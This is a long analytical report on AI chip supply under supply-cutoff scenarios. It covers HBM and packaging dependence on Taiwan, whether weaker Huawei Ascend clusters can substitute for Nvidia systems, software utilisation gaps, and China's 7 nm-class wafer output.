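If Taiwan's factories stopped (case A), the Korean and American memory makers would keep their DRAM lines. But their newest HBM stacks would be at risk, because TSMC makes some of the base dies. Through HBM3E, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, the memory makers produced base dies on their own DRAM lines. With HBM4 they began moving to logic processes, which make the dies faster and reduce their power use.

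| Type of HBM | Who makes the base die, and how | Case A: Taiwan stops | Case C: nothing finer than 7 nm-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, all three makers | The memory makers, on DRAM lines | Survives | Survives |
| HBM4, SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm-class | Lost at first | Survives |
| HBM4, Samsung | Samsung, 4 nm | Survives | Lost |
| HBM4, Micron | Micron, on DRAM lines | Survives | Survives |
| Nvidia's custom HBM (planned) | TSMC, 3 nm-class | Lost | Lost |

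The HBM4 entries come from TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) and an earlier TrendForce report on Micron. Hardwareluxx's *Für NVHBM* repeats a Korean newspaper's claim that Nvidia will require TSMC's 3 nm process for its custom base dies, even when Samsung makes the memory. SK hynix's HBM4 would remain available in case A if TSMC could make the base dies at one of its plants abroad.

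Dependence on TSMC is growing. Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its next generation of base dies (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*). SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel as a second source, which would reduce the risk.

Replacing the lost 12 nm dies would take few wafers. If a base die covers the whole 141 mm² footprint of an HBM4 stack, about 446 fit on a wafer. At 90% yield, one wafer would supply enough dies for 50 processors with eight stacks each, so a million processors would need 20,000 wafers. Many foundries outside Taiwan can process that many, but SK hynix would have to redesign the die for the new process and get its customers' approval. Until then, it could go back to making HBM3E.

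Samsung would face a harder choice in case A between making base dies and making processors. DonanımHaber's *Samsung'da HBM4 alarmı*, a Turkish report, says Samsung has set aside about half its 4 nm capacity for base dies. Processor designers would also want those lines, which would be among the few leading-edge ones left.

In case C, memory could keep improving for about one more generation. Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* reports TSMC's claim that a 12 nm base die can reach 16 gigabits a second per data pin, 60% more than TSMC quotes for HBM4. TSMC plans to use a 3 nm-class process for HBM5, which should double that rate. A failure of EUV machines would do more damage than a ban on fine logic chips, because Samsung and SK hynix also use EUV to print some layers of their newest DRAM.

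In both cases there would probably be enough HBM. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply world HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB in 2026. That is enough for 22 million chips with 192 GB each, the amount in Nvidia's original Blackwell. Making that many Blackwell-sized chips on a good 7 nm-class line would take about 96,000 wafers a month. Memory would run out first only if chipmakers used more 7 nm-class wafers than that for AI.

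### How much packaging stands outside Taiwan?

Packaging has limited AI chip production before. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm wafers. That is about 400,000 logic wafers and at least 540,000 packaging wafers, or roughly 1.4 packaging wafers per logic wafer. The shortage has since moved to 3 nm logic.

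The interposer in a CoWoS package usually carries only wiring, so an old fab can make it. The hard part is placing large dies and memory stacks accurately without cracking or warping them. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) cites TSMC's claim that over 98% of its largest packages now work. Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the package's base, which should make it cheaper.

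TSMC will have capacity for 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026, and its packaging partners another 50,000 to 60,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Much of the partners' capacity is also in Taiwan. An earlier TrendForce report expected the Taiwanese company ASE to reach 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month. Subtracting ASE's capacity leaves 25,000 to 40,000, or about 13% to 22% of the total. The true share outside Taiwan is probably lower, because the remainder may include more Taiwanese lines. However, the count seems to leave out Intel's and Samsung's own packaging methods, which would raise the share.

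The main alternatives outside Taiwan are at different stages:

- **Amkor**, an American company, has packaged Nvidia chips before. Amkor plans 33,000 m² of cleanroom in the first phase of its Arizona site and another 60,000 m² by the end of 2029. Nvidia is paying in advance for some of the American expansion, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*.
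- **Intel** is expanding in the United States, South Korea and Malaysia, as TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* notes. Its newest version of EMIB should reach high volume for customers in 2027.
- **Samsung** can supply logic, HBM and packaging together, but Bajarin (2026), in *The GPU Tsunami*, judges the packaging capacity it offers other companies to be far below TSMC's.
- **China** has JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and SJ Semiconductor. Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths, but none of these companies has a reliable public figure for AI packaging.

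At 1.4 packaging wafers per logic wafer, 25,000 to 40,000 packaging wafers a month would be enough for 18,000 to 29,000 logic wafers. In case A, packaging would therefore limit production if more than that many 7 nm-class and finer wafers were available for AI chips outside Taiwan. Older nodes also use packaging capacity less efficiently, because a 7 nm-class chip of Blackwell's size takes up the same space but provides 1.3 to 2.0 H100e instead of 2.5.

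Packaging would be easier to expand than logic. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI, and will have grown roughly ninefold by the end of 2026. An earlier DIGITIMES forecast for that date was lower, at 88,000. Companies outside Taiwan would expand more slowly at first, because many of the people who know how to run these lines work there.

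For China, packaging would become a problem only if the memory shortage ended. An Ascend 950 with four HBM stacks needs an interposer of roughly 1,500 mm², and about 30 of those fit on a wafer. Packaging the 18 million chips in the calculation above would take 50,000 wafers a month, a quarter of the world's 2026 total, while the 240,000 chips that domestic HBM supports would take fewer than 700 a month.

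### Can a chip do without HBM?

Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. Epoch AI infers this from the memory's modest bandwidth and a purported photograph showing it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. LPDDR avoids China's HBM shortage because it doesn't need HBM's vias and takes about a third as much wafer capacity per bit. CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume and announced two higher-capacity versions in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

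The drawback is lower bandwidth, since the 950PR moves 1.6 TB/s and the HBM version, the 950DT, moves 4 TB/s. If a model has 80 GB of weights that the chip must read in full for each new token, the 950PR could make at most 20 such passes a second, the 950DT 50 and Nvidia's B300 100. Each pass can produce one token for every user in a batch.

LPDDR and similar memory make scarce HBM go further but don't replace it. Chips with this memory can process prompts, but they still need chips with fast memory, such as HBM, to generate the answers. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which are used this way, and Nvidia sells a chip with nearly the same specifications, the RTX Pro 6000. Patel and colleagues were therefore too sweeping when they called such memory unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no later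 chip of this kind.

The American company Groq left external memory out of its first chip, which GlobalFoundries made at 14 nm. The chip keeps all its data in about 230 MB of memory on the logic die. That memory delivers about 80 TB/s, ten times the B300's bandwidth, so the chip can generate text very quickly for each user.

The design's weakness is memory capacity. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes 70 GB, so it has to be split across more than 300 chips. Each die covers about 725 mm², and a wafer holds about 73 of them, so one copy of the model would use more than four wafers even if every die worked. One Ascend 950DT could hold the same model. The chips also have to store the data that builds up during each conversation, and training needs still more memory. The design avoids HBM by using a large number of 14 nm wafers, which could suit a country with idle 14 nm lines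 and no HBM, mainly for serving small and medium-sized models quickly.

### Chiplets and stacked logic

A designer who cannot make transistors smaller can still fit more of them into a package, for example by dividing the processor into several smaller dies, called chiplets. This improves yield and lets the designer reserve the best available process for the arithmetic circuits. The circuits that communicate with memory and other chips gain little from a finer process, so they can be made on an older one. If they fill a quarter of a 7 nm die, moving them to a 14 nm die would leave room for a third more arithmetic circuits on every 7 nm wafer.

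Each added piece increases the chance that the package will fail. If each placement succeeded 99.5% of the time, 97% of packages with six pieces would work, but only 90% of those with 20 would. Each failed package wastes memory as well as logic, which is a heavy loss for a producer short of HBM.

The other way is to stack logic dies, as Huawei does with LogicFolding. Besides the 41% power saving, Huawei claims 54% more transistors per square millimetre and a 13% higher peak clock speed for its first folded phone chip. Epoch AI points out that the chip can't deliver the power saving and the speed gain at the same time, because the saving applies at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 V and the speed gain at the full 1.1 V.

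Huawei calculates the density gain by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. Folding shortens the wires and fits more logic into a package, but it does not put more transistors on a wafer, so a producer limited by wafers would gain little beyond the energy saving and any extra speed.

Stacking also makes the yield problem worse. If a fab bonds two wafers together before testing, it cannot choose which dies to pair, so a stack works only if both dies happen to be good. The table uses the same SMIC defect density as before and assumes that bonding never fails.

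| Die size | Yield of one die | Yield of an untested pair | Working stacks from two wafers, untested | Working stacks from two wafers, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 49% | 225 | 321 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) | 35% | 12% | 18 | 51 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 1.5% | 1 | 8 |

Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would almost triple the output at 400 mm². This requires a different machine, which picks up single dies and aligns them to within about a micrometre. According to Epoch AI, LogicFolding depends most on the machines that bond whole wafers. China can buy both kinds of machine, since US export controls do not cover them.

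Stacked logic also runs hotter. If an AI chip doubled its logic in the same footprint and kept the full 41% power saving, it would give off 18% more heat per square millimetre, or twice as much without the saving. Heat from the layer farther from the cooler would also have to pass through the other layer.

Huawei plans to practise folding on several generations of phone chips before it folds its first AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Its phone roadmap shows density rising by only about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030 and then by 37% in 2031. Epoch AI suggests the jump may come from adding a third layer or folding more of the chip. A third layer would probably need vias through the logic dies, and American controls cover the machines that fill those vias with copper.

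## Can a larger cluster of weaker chips replace a smaller one of strong chips?

Weaker chips can replace stronger ones, but it takes more of them than the gap in peak speed suggests. Training a large model on Huawei's Ascend 910C probably takes about four times as many chips as on Nvidia's Blackwell if engineers have tuned the software, and about twelve times as many if they have not. Serving a finished model is easier because the work can be split among groups of chips, and the groups rarely need to exchange data with each other.

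### Why adding chips is not the same as adding compute

The compute a cluster delivers is

useful compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into the model's own calculations. To measure it, engineers divide the number of operations a training step requires by the number the chips could have done in the time the step took.

Utilisation falls as a cluster grows because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Suppose 10,000 chips spend 8 seconds of each step calculating and 2 seconds waiting for data, so utilisation is at most 80%. If 40,000 chips shared the same step, the calculating would take 2 seconds, but the waiting might still take 2. The step would then take 4 seconds instead of 10, so four times the chips would give only 2.5 times the speed. Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by sending data while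 the chips calculate. They can also give each chip more data per step, though the model eventually learns less per example when batches get very large.

Failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip and its share of the network stopped the run once in five years (an illustrative rate), 10,000 chips would stop it every 4.4 hours and 41,000 would stop it about once an hour. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the smaller cluster would lose about 4% of its time and the larger one about 16%.

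The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's report *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) measures how 910C chips spend their time when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With a publicly available training recipe, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Almost half of that communication time went on combining partial results from chips that shared a calculation or a batch of data. Another 37% of it went on passing results along a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and often waits for the group before it.

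Weak chips add to this traffic because each one holds less of the model. Each 910C die has 64 GB of memory, and a simple layout would split every large matrix among four dies. For part of the model, the institute's engineers split the matrices between two dies instead, which reduced the traffic.

Small delays also matter more in a large cluster, because every chip waits for the slowest one. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei stopped background programs from interrupting the processors that feed the chips. This raised throughput by 1–2% in small tests and by 10–15% in large clusters.

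The formula gives a rough estimate of how many 910Cs could replace 10,000 Blackwell chips in training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software, puts an H100's useful compute at 0.37 PFLOPS when training the model DeepSeek-V3. Blackwell chips process about three times as many tokens per second, which implies about 1.1 PFLOPS. For the 910C, the institute measured 12% utilisation with the public recipe and 34% after tuning.

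| | Peak 16-bit rate per chip, PFLOPS | Utilisation | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 | 44% | 10,000 |
| Ascend 910C, tuned software | 0.78 | 34% | 41,000 |
| Ascend 910C, public recipe | 0.78 | 12% | 121,000 |

Based on peak rates alone, the estimate would be 32,000 chips. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from different models and possibly different counting rules. Blackwell's 44% is also partly due to number formats, since the Nvidia runs used 8-bit arithmetic and the table divides by the 16-bit peak. The H100's utilisation is 37% against its 16-bit peak but only 19% against its 8-bit peak. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but the Ascend 950 does.

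The table covers case B, in which one country loses its supply. In cases A and C, Nvidia's own designs on a 7 nm-class process would each deliver roughly half to four fifths of a Blackwell's compute. Replacing 10,000 Blackwells would take 12,500 to 19,000 of these chips, using the same software and kind of network.

### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoD against Nvidia's rack

Huawei makes up for weak chips by joining more of them in a scale-up domain, the group of chips connected by a system's fastest network. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for each domain. The last column is calculated on the assumption that Rubin's 8-bit rate is half its 4-bit rate.

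| System | Chips | Bandwidth per chip, each way | Full bandwidth between any chips? | Peak compute, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes | 180 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes | 300 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes | 640 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s into a shared network | No | 4,100 |

CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for switches, with copper links within each rack and optical links between racks. Zuo and colleagues report that the chips sit in 48 servers of eight, each with seven switch chips. Each switch chip connects to its own set of 16 central switch chips, and every central switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server. The links out of a server can therefore carry as much data as its chips can send, which keeps the network at full speed across all the racks. Huawei measured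 a bandwidth loss of under 3% between servers and an extra delay of less than a microsecond.

Switch ports also limit the system to 384 chips. Its 48 servers use every port on the central switches, so a larger system would need bigger switches, another layer of switches, or links shared between chips. CloudMatrix already uses 448 switch chips for its 384 AI chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei gets its scale-up network switches from TSMC through shell companies and is stockpiling them. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make the switches as well. It could probably spare the wafers as long as HBM supply limits production more than wafer supply does.

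Huawei chose shared links for its SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026. The system has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each pod and eight pods joined by a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct connections, while data for a distant chip crosses several links that other chips are also using. The 1 TB/s in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the rate at the far end could be much lower.

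Chip counts alone, 8,192 against 72, are therefore a poor guide to which system is better. The SuperPoD has about as much peak compute as 23 Blackwell racks or six Rubin racks, but much of its network is slower than the connections inside those racks. If every chip sent data evenly to all the others, less than 1% would stay in the sender's rack and 87.5% would leave its pod, so the software has to keep most traffic local. The most useful measure would be the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published it.

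Outside the rack, Nvidia's bandwidth drops ninefold, to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Nvidia accepts this because its chips are strong enough that most of the heavy communication stays within a rack of 72. Connecting more chips at the higher bandwidth would need more switches and optical parts, which cost money, use power and can fail. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even the 72-chip Blackwell rack, so Huawei will probably find it hard to build and maintain systems more than 100 times as large.

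Large domains with uneven bandwidth can still work well. Google connects up to 9,216 of its AI chips in a grid where speed also depends on which chips are exchanging data, and it trains its own models on these systems, though it has spent years writing software for them.

### Which work suits many weak chips?

A company serving a model to the public can run many independent copies of it, each on its own group of chips, so doubling the number of groups doubles the number of users it can serve. Weaker chips are at little disadvantage here as long as each group can hold the model and respond quickly enough.

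The larger domain is most useful for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, choosing 8 of 256 experts in each layer. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more memory bandwidth and leaves each chip with fewer experts to run.

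DeepSeek spreads the model over 144 Nvidia H800 chips to generate text, with two of the 256 experts and one shared expert on each chip. Zuo and colleagues spread it over 320 Ascend dies and put a single expert on each. This multiplies the number of messages, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei says that 96% of them are only two bytes long. The number of messages a chip can handle per second therefore matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

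Fast responses are harder to deliver with weak chips. Huawei measured 1,943 tokens a second for each 910C when each token could take up to 50 milliseconds. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the rate fell to 538, because the system had to handle fewer requests at a time. An operator who needs answers that fast would need 3.6 times as many chips for the same output.

Training has to coordinate the whole cluster. Expert traffic is manageable on CloudMatrix, where it took only 14.5% of communication time in the Shenzhen measurements. Most of the rest went to combining partial results and passing data between pipeline stages, and spreading the experts more widely does not reduce either.

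### What have developers trained on Ascend?

Chinese developers have trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters on Ascend chips, though on clusters far smaller than the tens of thousands of chips that frontier models need. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei reported that its conventional model with 135 billion parameters beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama on almost all the major language tests the company ran. The larger runs used mixture-of-experts models.

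| Model and developer | Parameters | Hardware | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei), early setup | 718 billion | about 4,000 Ascend chips | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, improved setup | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend chips | 30.0% |
| TeleChat3-MoE (China Telecom) | 1.1 trillion | 8,192 Ascend devices | no figure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, further training only (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute) | 1.6 trillion | CloudMatrix 384 | 34.2% |
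| DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia chips, for comparison | 671 billion | 1,024 H100s | 37% of 16-bit peak |

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's report on its 718-billion-parameter model, is the clearest test of the formula. Huawei used 1.5 times as many chips and raised utilisation 1.6-fold, so useful compute should have risen 2.4-fold. Throughput did rise 2.4-fold, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, with more than half of the gain coming from higher utilisation.

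Some of that improvement came from cutting idle time in the pipeline. Huawei divided the model among 16 groups of chips and gave each group two separate sets of layers, which evened out the work and reduced the idle share from 19% to 10.5%. Huawei also rearranged the expert traffic to keep most of it inside servers, where links are faster.

Huawei also designed the model around the chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 possible model shapes and chose one that ran well on Ascend. In simulation, a 61-layer candidate trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical 66-layer one. A developer with its own architecture would not have that advantage and would probably start closer to the 12% that the Shenzhen institute got before tuning.

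Utilisation figures are also easy to inflate. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a report on training tests with 910C systems, counts computation only for the pairs of tokens that the model compares, about half of all possible pairs, and only for the experts that each token uses. Counting every pair would give a higher utilisation for the same speed. The report also takes the peak rate as about 353 TFLOPS, apparently for one of the 910C's two dies, whereas CloudMatrix's advertised total works out to 390 per die. Using the lower peak would raise a utilisation of 31% to 34%.

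These runs come mostly from Huawei and its partners, and outsiders have not repeated the measurements. Liu and colleagues claim high utilisation for TeleChat3-MoE but give no figure. The Shenzhen project started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained, so it does not show that Ascend could have handled the original training, which takes far more compute.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips is the main evidence against substitution. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported in September 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Neither account explains what went wrong, so the fault could have been in the chips, the network, the software or the model's design.

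Huawei's Pangu results, also published in 2025, show that its hardware could train a large model when Huawei itself chose the model and wrote the software. DeepSeek's failure suggests that a very capable outside team could not yet do the same, even with Huawei's help. DeepSeek's experience is more relevant to a country that had lost its supply of Nvidia chips, because most of its AI developers would be using another company's chips.

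None of these runs establishes how well SMIC's chips would perform in a large cluster, because most 910C dies came from TSMC and nobody has yet published a training run of this size on the 950.

### How much of the gap is software?

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, translates a developer's program into instructions that Nvidia's chips run efficiently. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and has the same main layers: a driver, a runtime that manages the chip, and libraries of ready-made operations. Zuo and colleagues say that adapters for common AI frameworks make moving existing programs to Ascend "almost friction-free". A program may well run after the move, but the Shenzhen measurements show that it can run at a third of its achievable speed.

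The institute found that the slow operations were often those new to the platform. Matrix multiplication, which every AI model uses and Huawei has optimised for years, kept the chip's arithmetic units busy over 85% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention, which compares each token with only selected earlier ones, was new. In its backward pass, the chip spent most of its time moving data, and the arithmetic units were busy only 9.5% of the time. The operation took more computing time than any other.

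A single training step also launched more than 200,000 operations, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. Starting each one takes time, so the engineers merged many small operations into fewer large ones. Short operations caused a different problem for Liu and colleagues, whose chips registered the gaps between them as idle time and slowed their clocks to save power. A firmware change raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 devices.

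Problems like these appear only when developers run large, demanding models. Epoch AI argues that Nvidia built its lead by fixing the bottlenecks that leading AI companies found when they pushed its chips to their limits. China's shortage of Nvidia chips could start the same cycle for Huawei. Developers with too little compute have a strong reason to tune their programs, and each problem they report helps Huawei improve CANN and design its next chip. Chinese developers also publish more of their work than American ones, so one team's fix can help the others.

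There is evidence for this, but it is recent. Utilisation rose 2.9-fold in the Shenzhen project and 1.6-fold in Huawei's. Huawei has released much of CANN's code and committed tens of thousands of chips to outside developers. Its 950 can run code written in CUDA's style, which should make it easier to move programs to it. Other Chinese chip designers are doing similar work, and Moore Threads has adapted its platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to Ma.

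However, Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, which takes the most demanding users away from Ascend. Patel and colleagues found in September 2025 that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips. Some optimisation work also has to be repeated, because each new model design brings operations that nobody has optimised for Ascend. AI tools can speed this up, and the Shenzhen institute built one that rewrites slow operations and tests the results. But these tools work better for CUDA, because they were trained on far more public CUDA code.

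After a complete cutoff, developers could no longer choose Nvidia, so they would probably learn to use the alternatives faster. For several years, though, their programs would run at a fraction of their potential speed. Nvidia's software would also keep improving. Epoch AI cites measurements of 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second per chip on the same Blackwell hardware with two different serving programs, so large gains are possible even on a mature platform.

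In training, a well-tuned Ascend system has less left to gain. Raising its utilisation from 34% to the 44% estimated for Blackwell would add about 30% to its useful compute, and some of that gap comes from number formats rather than software. Raising a badly tuned system from 12% to the same level would multiply its useful compute by 3.8. Better software could therefore recover much of the compute a country loses when it first switches to its own chips. It could not keep compute growing for long, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and in practice stays well below it.

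## How much AI compute has China made on older nodes?

Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips, will probably produce about 0.88 million H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Only a little over half of that can be made with both Chinese logic and Chinese memory. The rest depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Most of its earlier chips also used foreign parts, so 2026 is the first year in which Chinese output is much of a guide to what older nodes can produce without them.

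### How far is China from a true cutoff?

China is the closest real-world test of case B, in which governments deny supply to one country. But foreign dies, memory, machines and computing time have kept reaching it since the United States introduced its controls in 2022.

Logic dies from TSMC made the biggest difference to Huawei's output. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through a company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. At $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, so each wafer would have given 58 working dies out of about 80. That 73% yield is plausible for TSMC, so the two estimates are consistent. The dies were enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, or 1.1 million H100e, before any packaging failures. Government sources gave CSIS, a Washington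 think tank, a lower count of more than 2 million dies, Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

Chinese companies got their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a similar way. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks they had accumulated. After the controls on HBM took effect, the distributors CoAsia and Faraday sent more into China attached to chips that did not work. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it, but that other smuggling may have continued.

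Chinese companies also kept getting Nvidia chips, both legally and through smuggling. After the first controls, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between chips, which brought them under the legal limit without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold them as the A800. The US government later banned the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, and then let sales resume. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from Nvidia servers to dummy machines, to hide that the real servers had gone to China.

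Other companies rented AI chips in data centres abroad. Chinese firms could not buy the best chips but appeared free to use them there, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory inflate the figures for Chinese chip production. Nvidia's chips and rented computing time do not, but they reduce the pressure on Chinese buyers to use domestic chips. Access to TSMC also frees capacity at SMIC. Oppo and Xiaomi have their phone processors made at TSMC, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have a server processor made there. In a complete cutoff, all of these chips would compete with AI chips for SMIC's capacity.

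In one respect, China is worse off than fabs elsewhere would be after a cutoff, because export controls also limit the equipment it can buy and have serviced. Its record therefore understates what the rest of the world could make on older nodes if it lost only Taiwan. A country that lost every foreign supplier would make less than China's record suggests.

### How did SMIC reach 7 nm without EUV?

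SMIC made 7 nm-class chips using only DUV lithography, as TSMC had done with its first 7 nm process. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions earlier reports that SMIC copied TSMC's process. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips reached the mass market in 2023 in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The Kirin 9030 later used SMIC's denser N+3 process.

The machines behind this are immersion scanners, DUV machines with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The finest repeating pattern a scanner can print in one pass is roughly

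pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

The smallest pitch, or distance from one line to the next, that a fab can print in a single exposure depends on the wavelength of the light, the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and a factor k, which depends on how well the fab controls the process. With 193 nm DUV light, a k of about 0.28, and the 1.35 NA made possible by water between the lens and the wafer, that pitch is 80 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm, so a fab has to print it in at least two patterns.

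Patel and colleagues consider the NXT:1980, one of ASML's older immersion scanners, perfectly capable of making 7 nm-class logic, and probably chips on finer processes if a government subsidises the slow output and low yield. In September 2025 ASML could still ship it to China, including to some SMIC sites.

China cannot buy the scanners that align successive patterns most accurately. According to heise online, the limit is an accuracy of 1.5 nm, while the best machines achieve less than 1 nm. If two neighbouring wires should be 20 nm apart and each is printed 1.5 nm closer to the other, the gap shrinks by 3 nm, or 15%. Some of those wires will touch or leak current.

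Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC also acquired American etching, deposition and inspection tools from two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, which had bought them after promising to make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. The deal closed in early 2025. Patel and colleagues write that the United States usually announces controls well in advance, and that Japan and the Netherlands often match them six months later or not at all. Chinese fabs use the extra time to order years' worth of machines.

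China's second-largest contract chipmaker, Hua Hong, has also started on 7 nm chips. According to heise online, Reuters' sources expect it to process several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, with the Chinese chip designer Biren as a customer. Huawei reportedly helped, and heise online suggests Hua Hong may have adopted SMIC's process. The 7 nm business is still marginal for Hua Hong. Feng (2026), in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*, quotes its chairman on growing demand for microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips.

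Huawei is building fabs as well. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that its fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. By February 2026 the fabs seemed much less advanced than those reports had suggested. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which summarises an article in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, describes one Huawei-linked company as a site for research and pilot production and another as still aiming to make chips finer than 10 nm.

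### How many 7 nm-class wafers does China process?

Published figures for 2025 and early 2026 differ by more than a factor of two.

| Source | Date | Wafers a month | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's industry sources, from Zafar | early 2025 | 50,000 by the end of 2025 | SMIC's target for 7 nm |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
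| Nikkei's sources, from TrendForce | February 2026 | under 20,000 | China's current output at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm performance levels |
| The same | February 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years | Target for the same output |
| The same | February 2026 | another 500,000 by 2030 | A more ambitious government target |

Neither TrendForce nor Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a time period for Nikkei's numbers, but they are almost certainly monthly. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and ten million phone chips the size of the Kirin 9020 would take about 31,000 wafers at the 70% yield Epoch AI assumes. An output of 20,000 wafers a year would not be enough for Huawei's phones alone.

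Much of the difference comes from whether a source counts capacity, actual output or a target. New lines take months to reach full speed, and a target may never be met. Capacity also depends on the process. A set of scanners that can handle 45,000 wafers a month at 50 exposures per wafer can handle only 37,500 at 60, so moving from N+2 to the denser N+3, which needs more exposures, reduces the number of wafers the same machines can process.

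Demand from SMIC's customers in 2026 is a useful check. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's AI chips and assumes 30 million phone chips, an 80% packaging yield for AI chips and the SMIC yields calculated earlier. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival in AI chips, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, with yields of about 20% on its largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The table treats each Cambricon chip as a single 665 mm² die.

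| Product | Chips in 2026 | Working chips per wafer | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, both versions | 1.07 million | 25 | 4,500 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 7 | 6,400 |
| Cambricon | 500,000 | 16 | 3,300 |
| Huawei phone chips | 30 million | 321 | 7,800 |
| Total | | | 22,000 |

If Huawei still had enough TSMC dies, or SMIC dies left over from 2025, to build the 910Cs, the total would fall to about 16,000. Smaller designers and Huawei's other processors would add to that. These products therefore need roughly as many wafers as Nikkei's sources say China produces, and far fewer than the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC could process.

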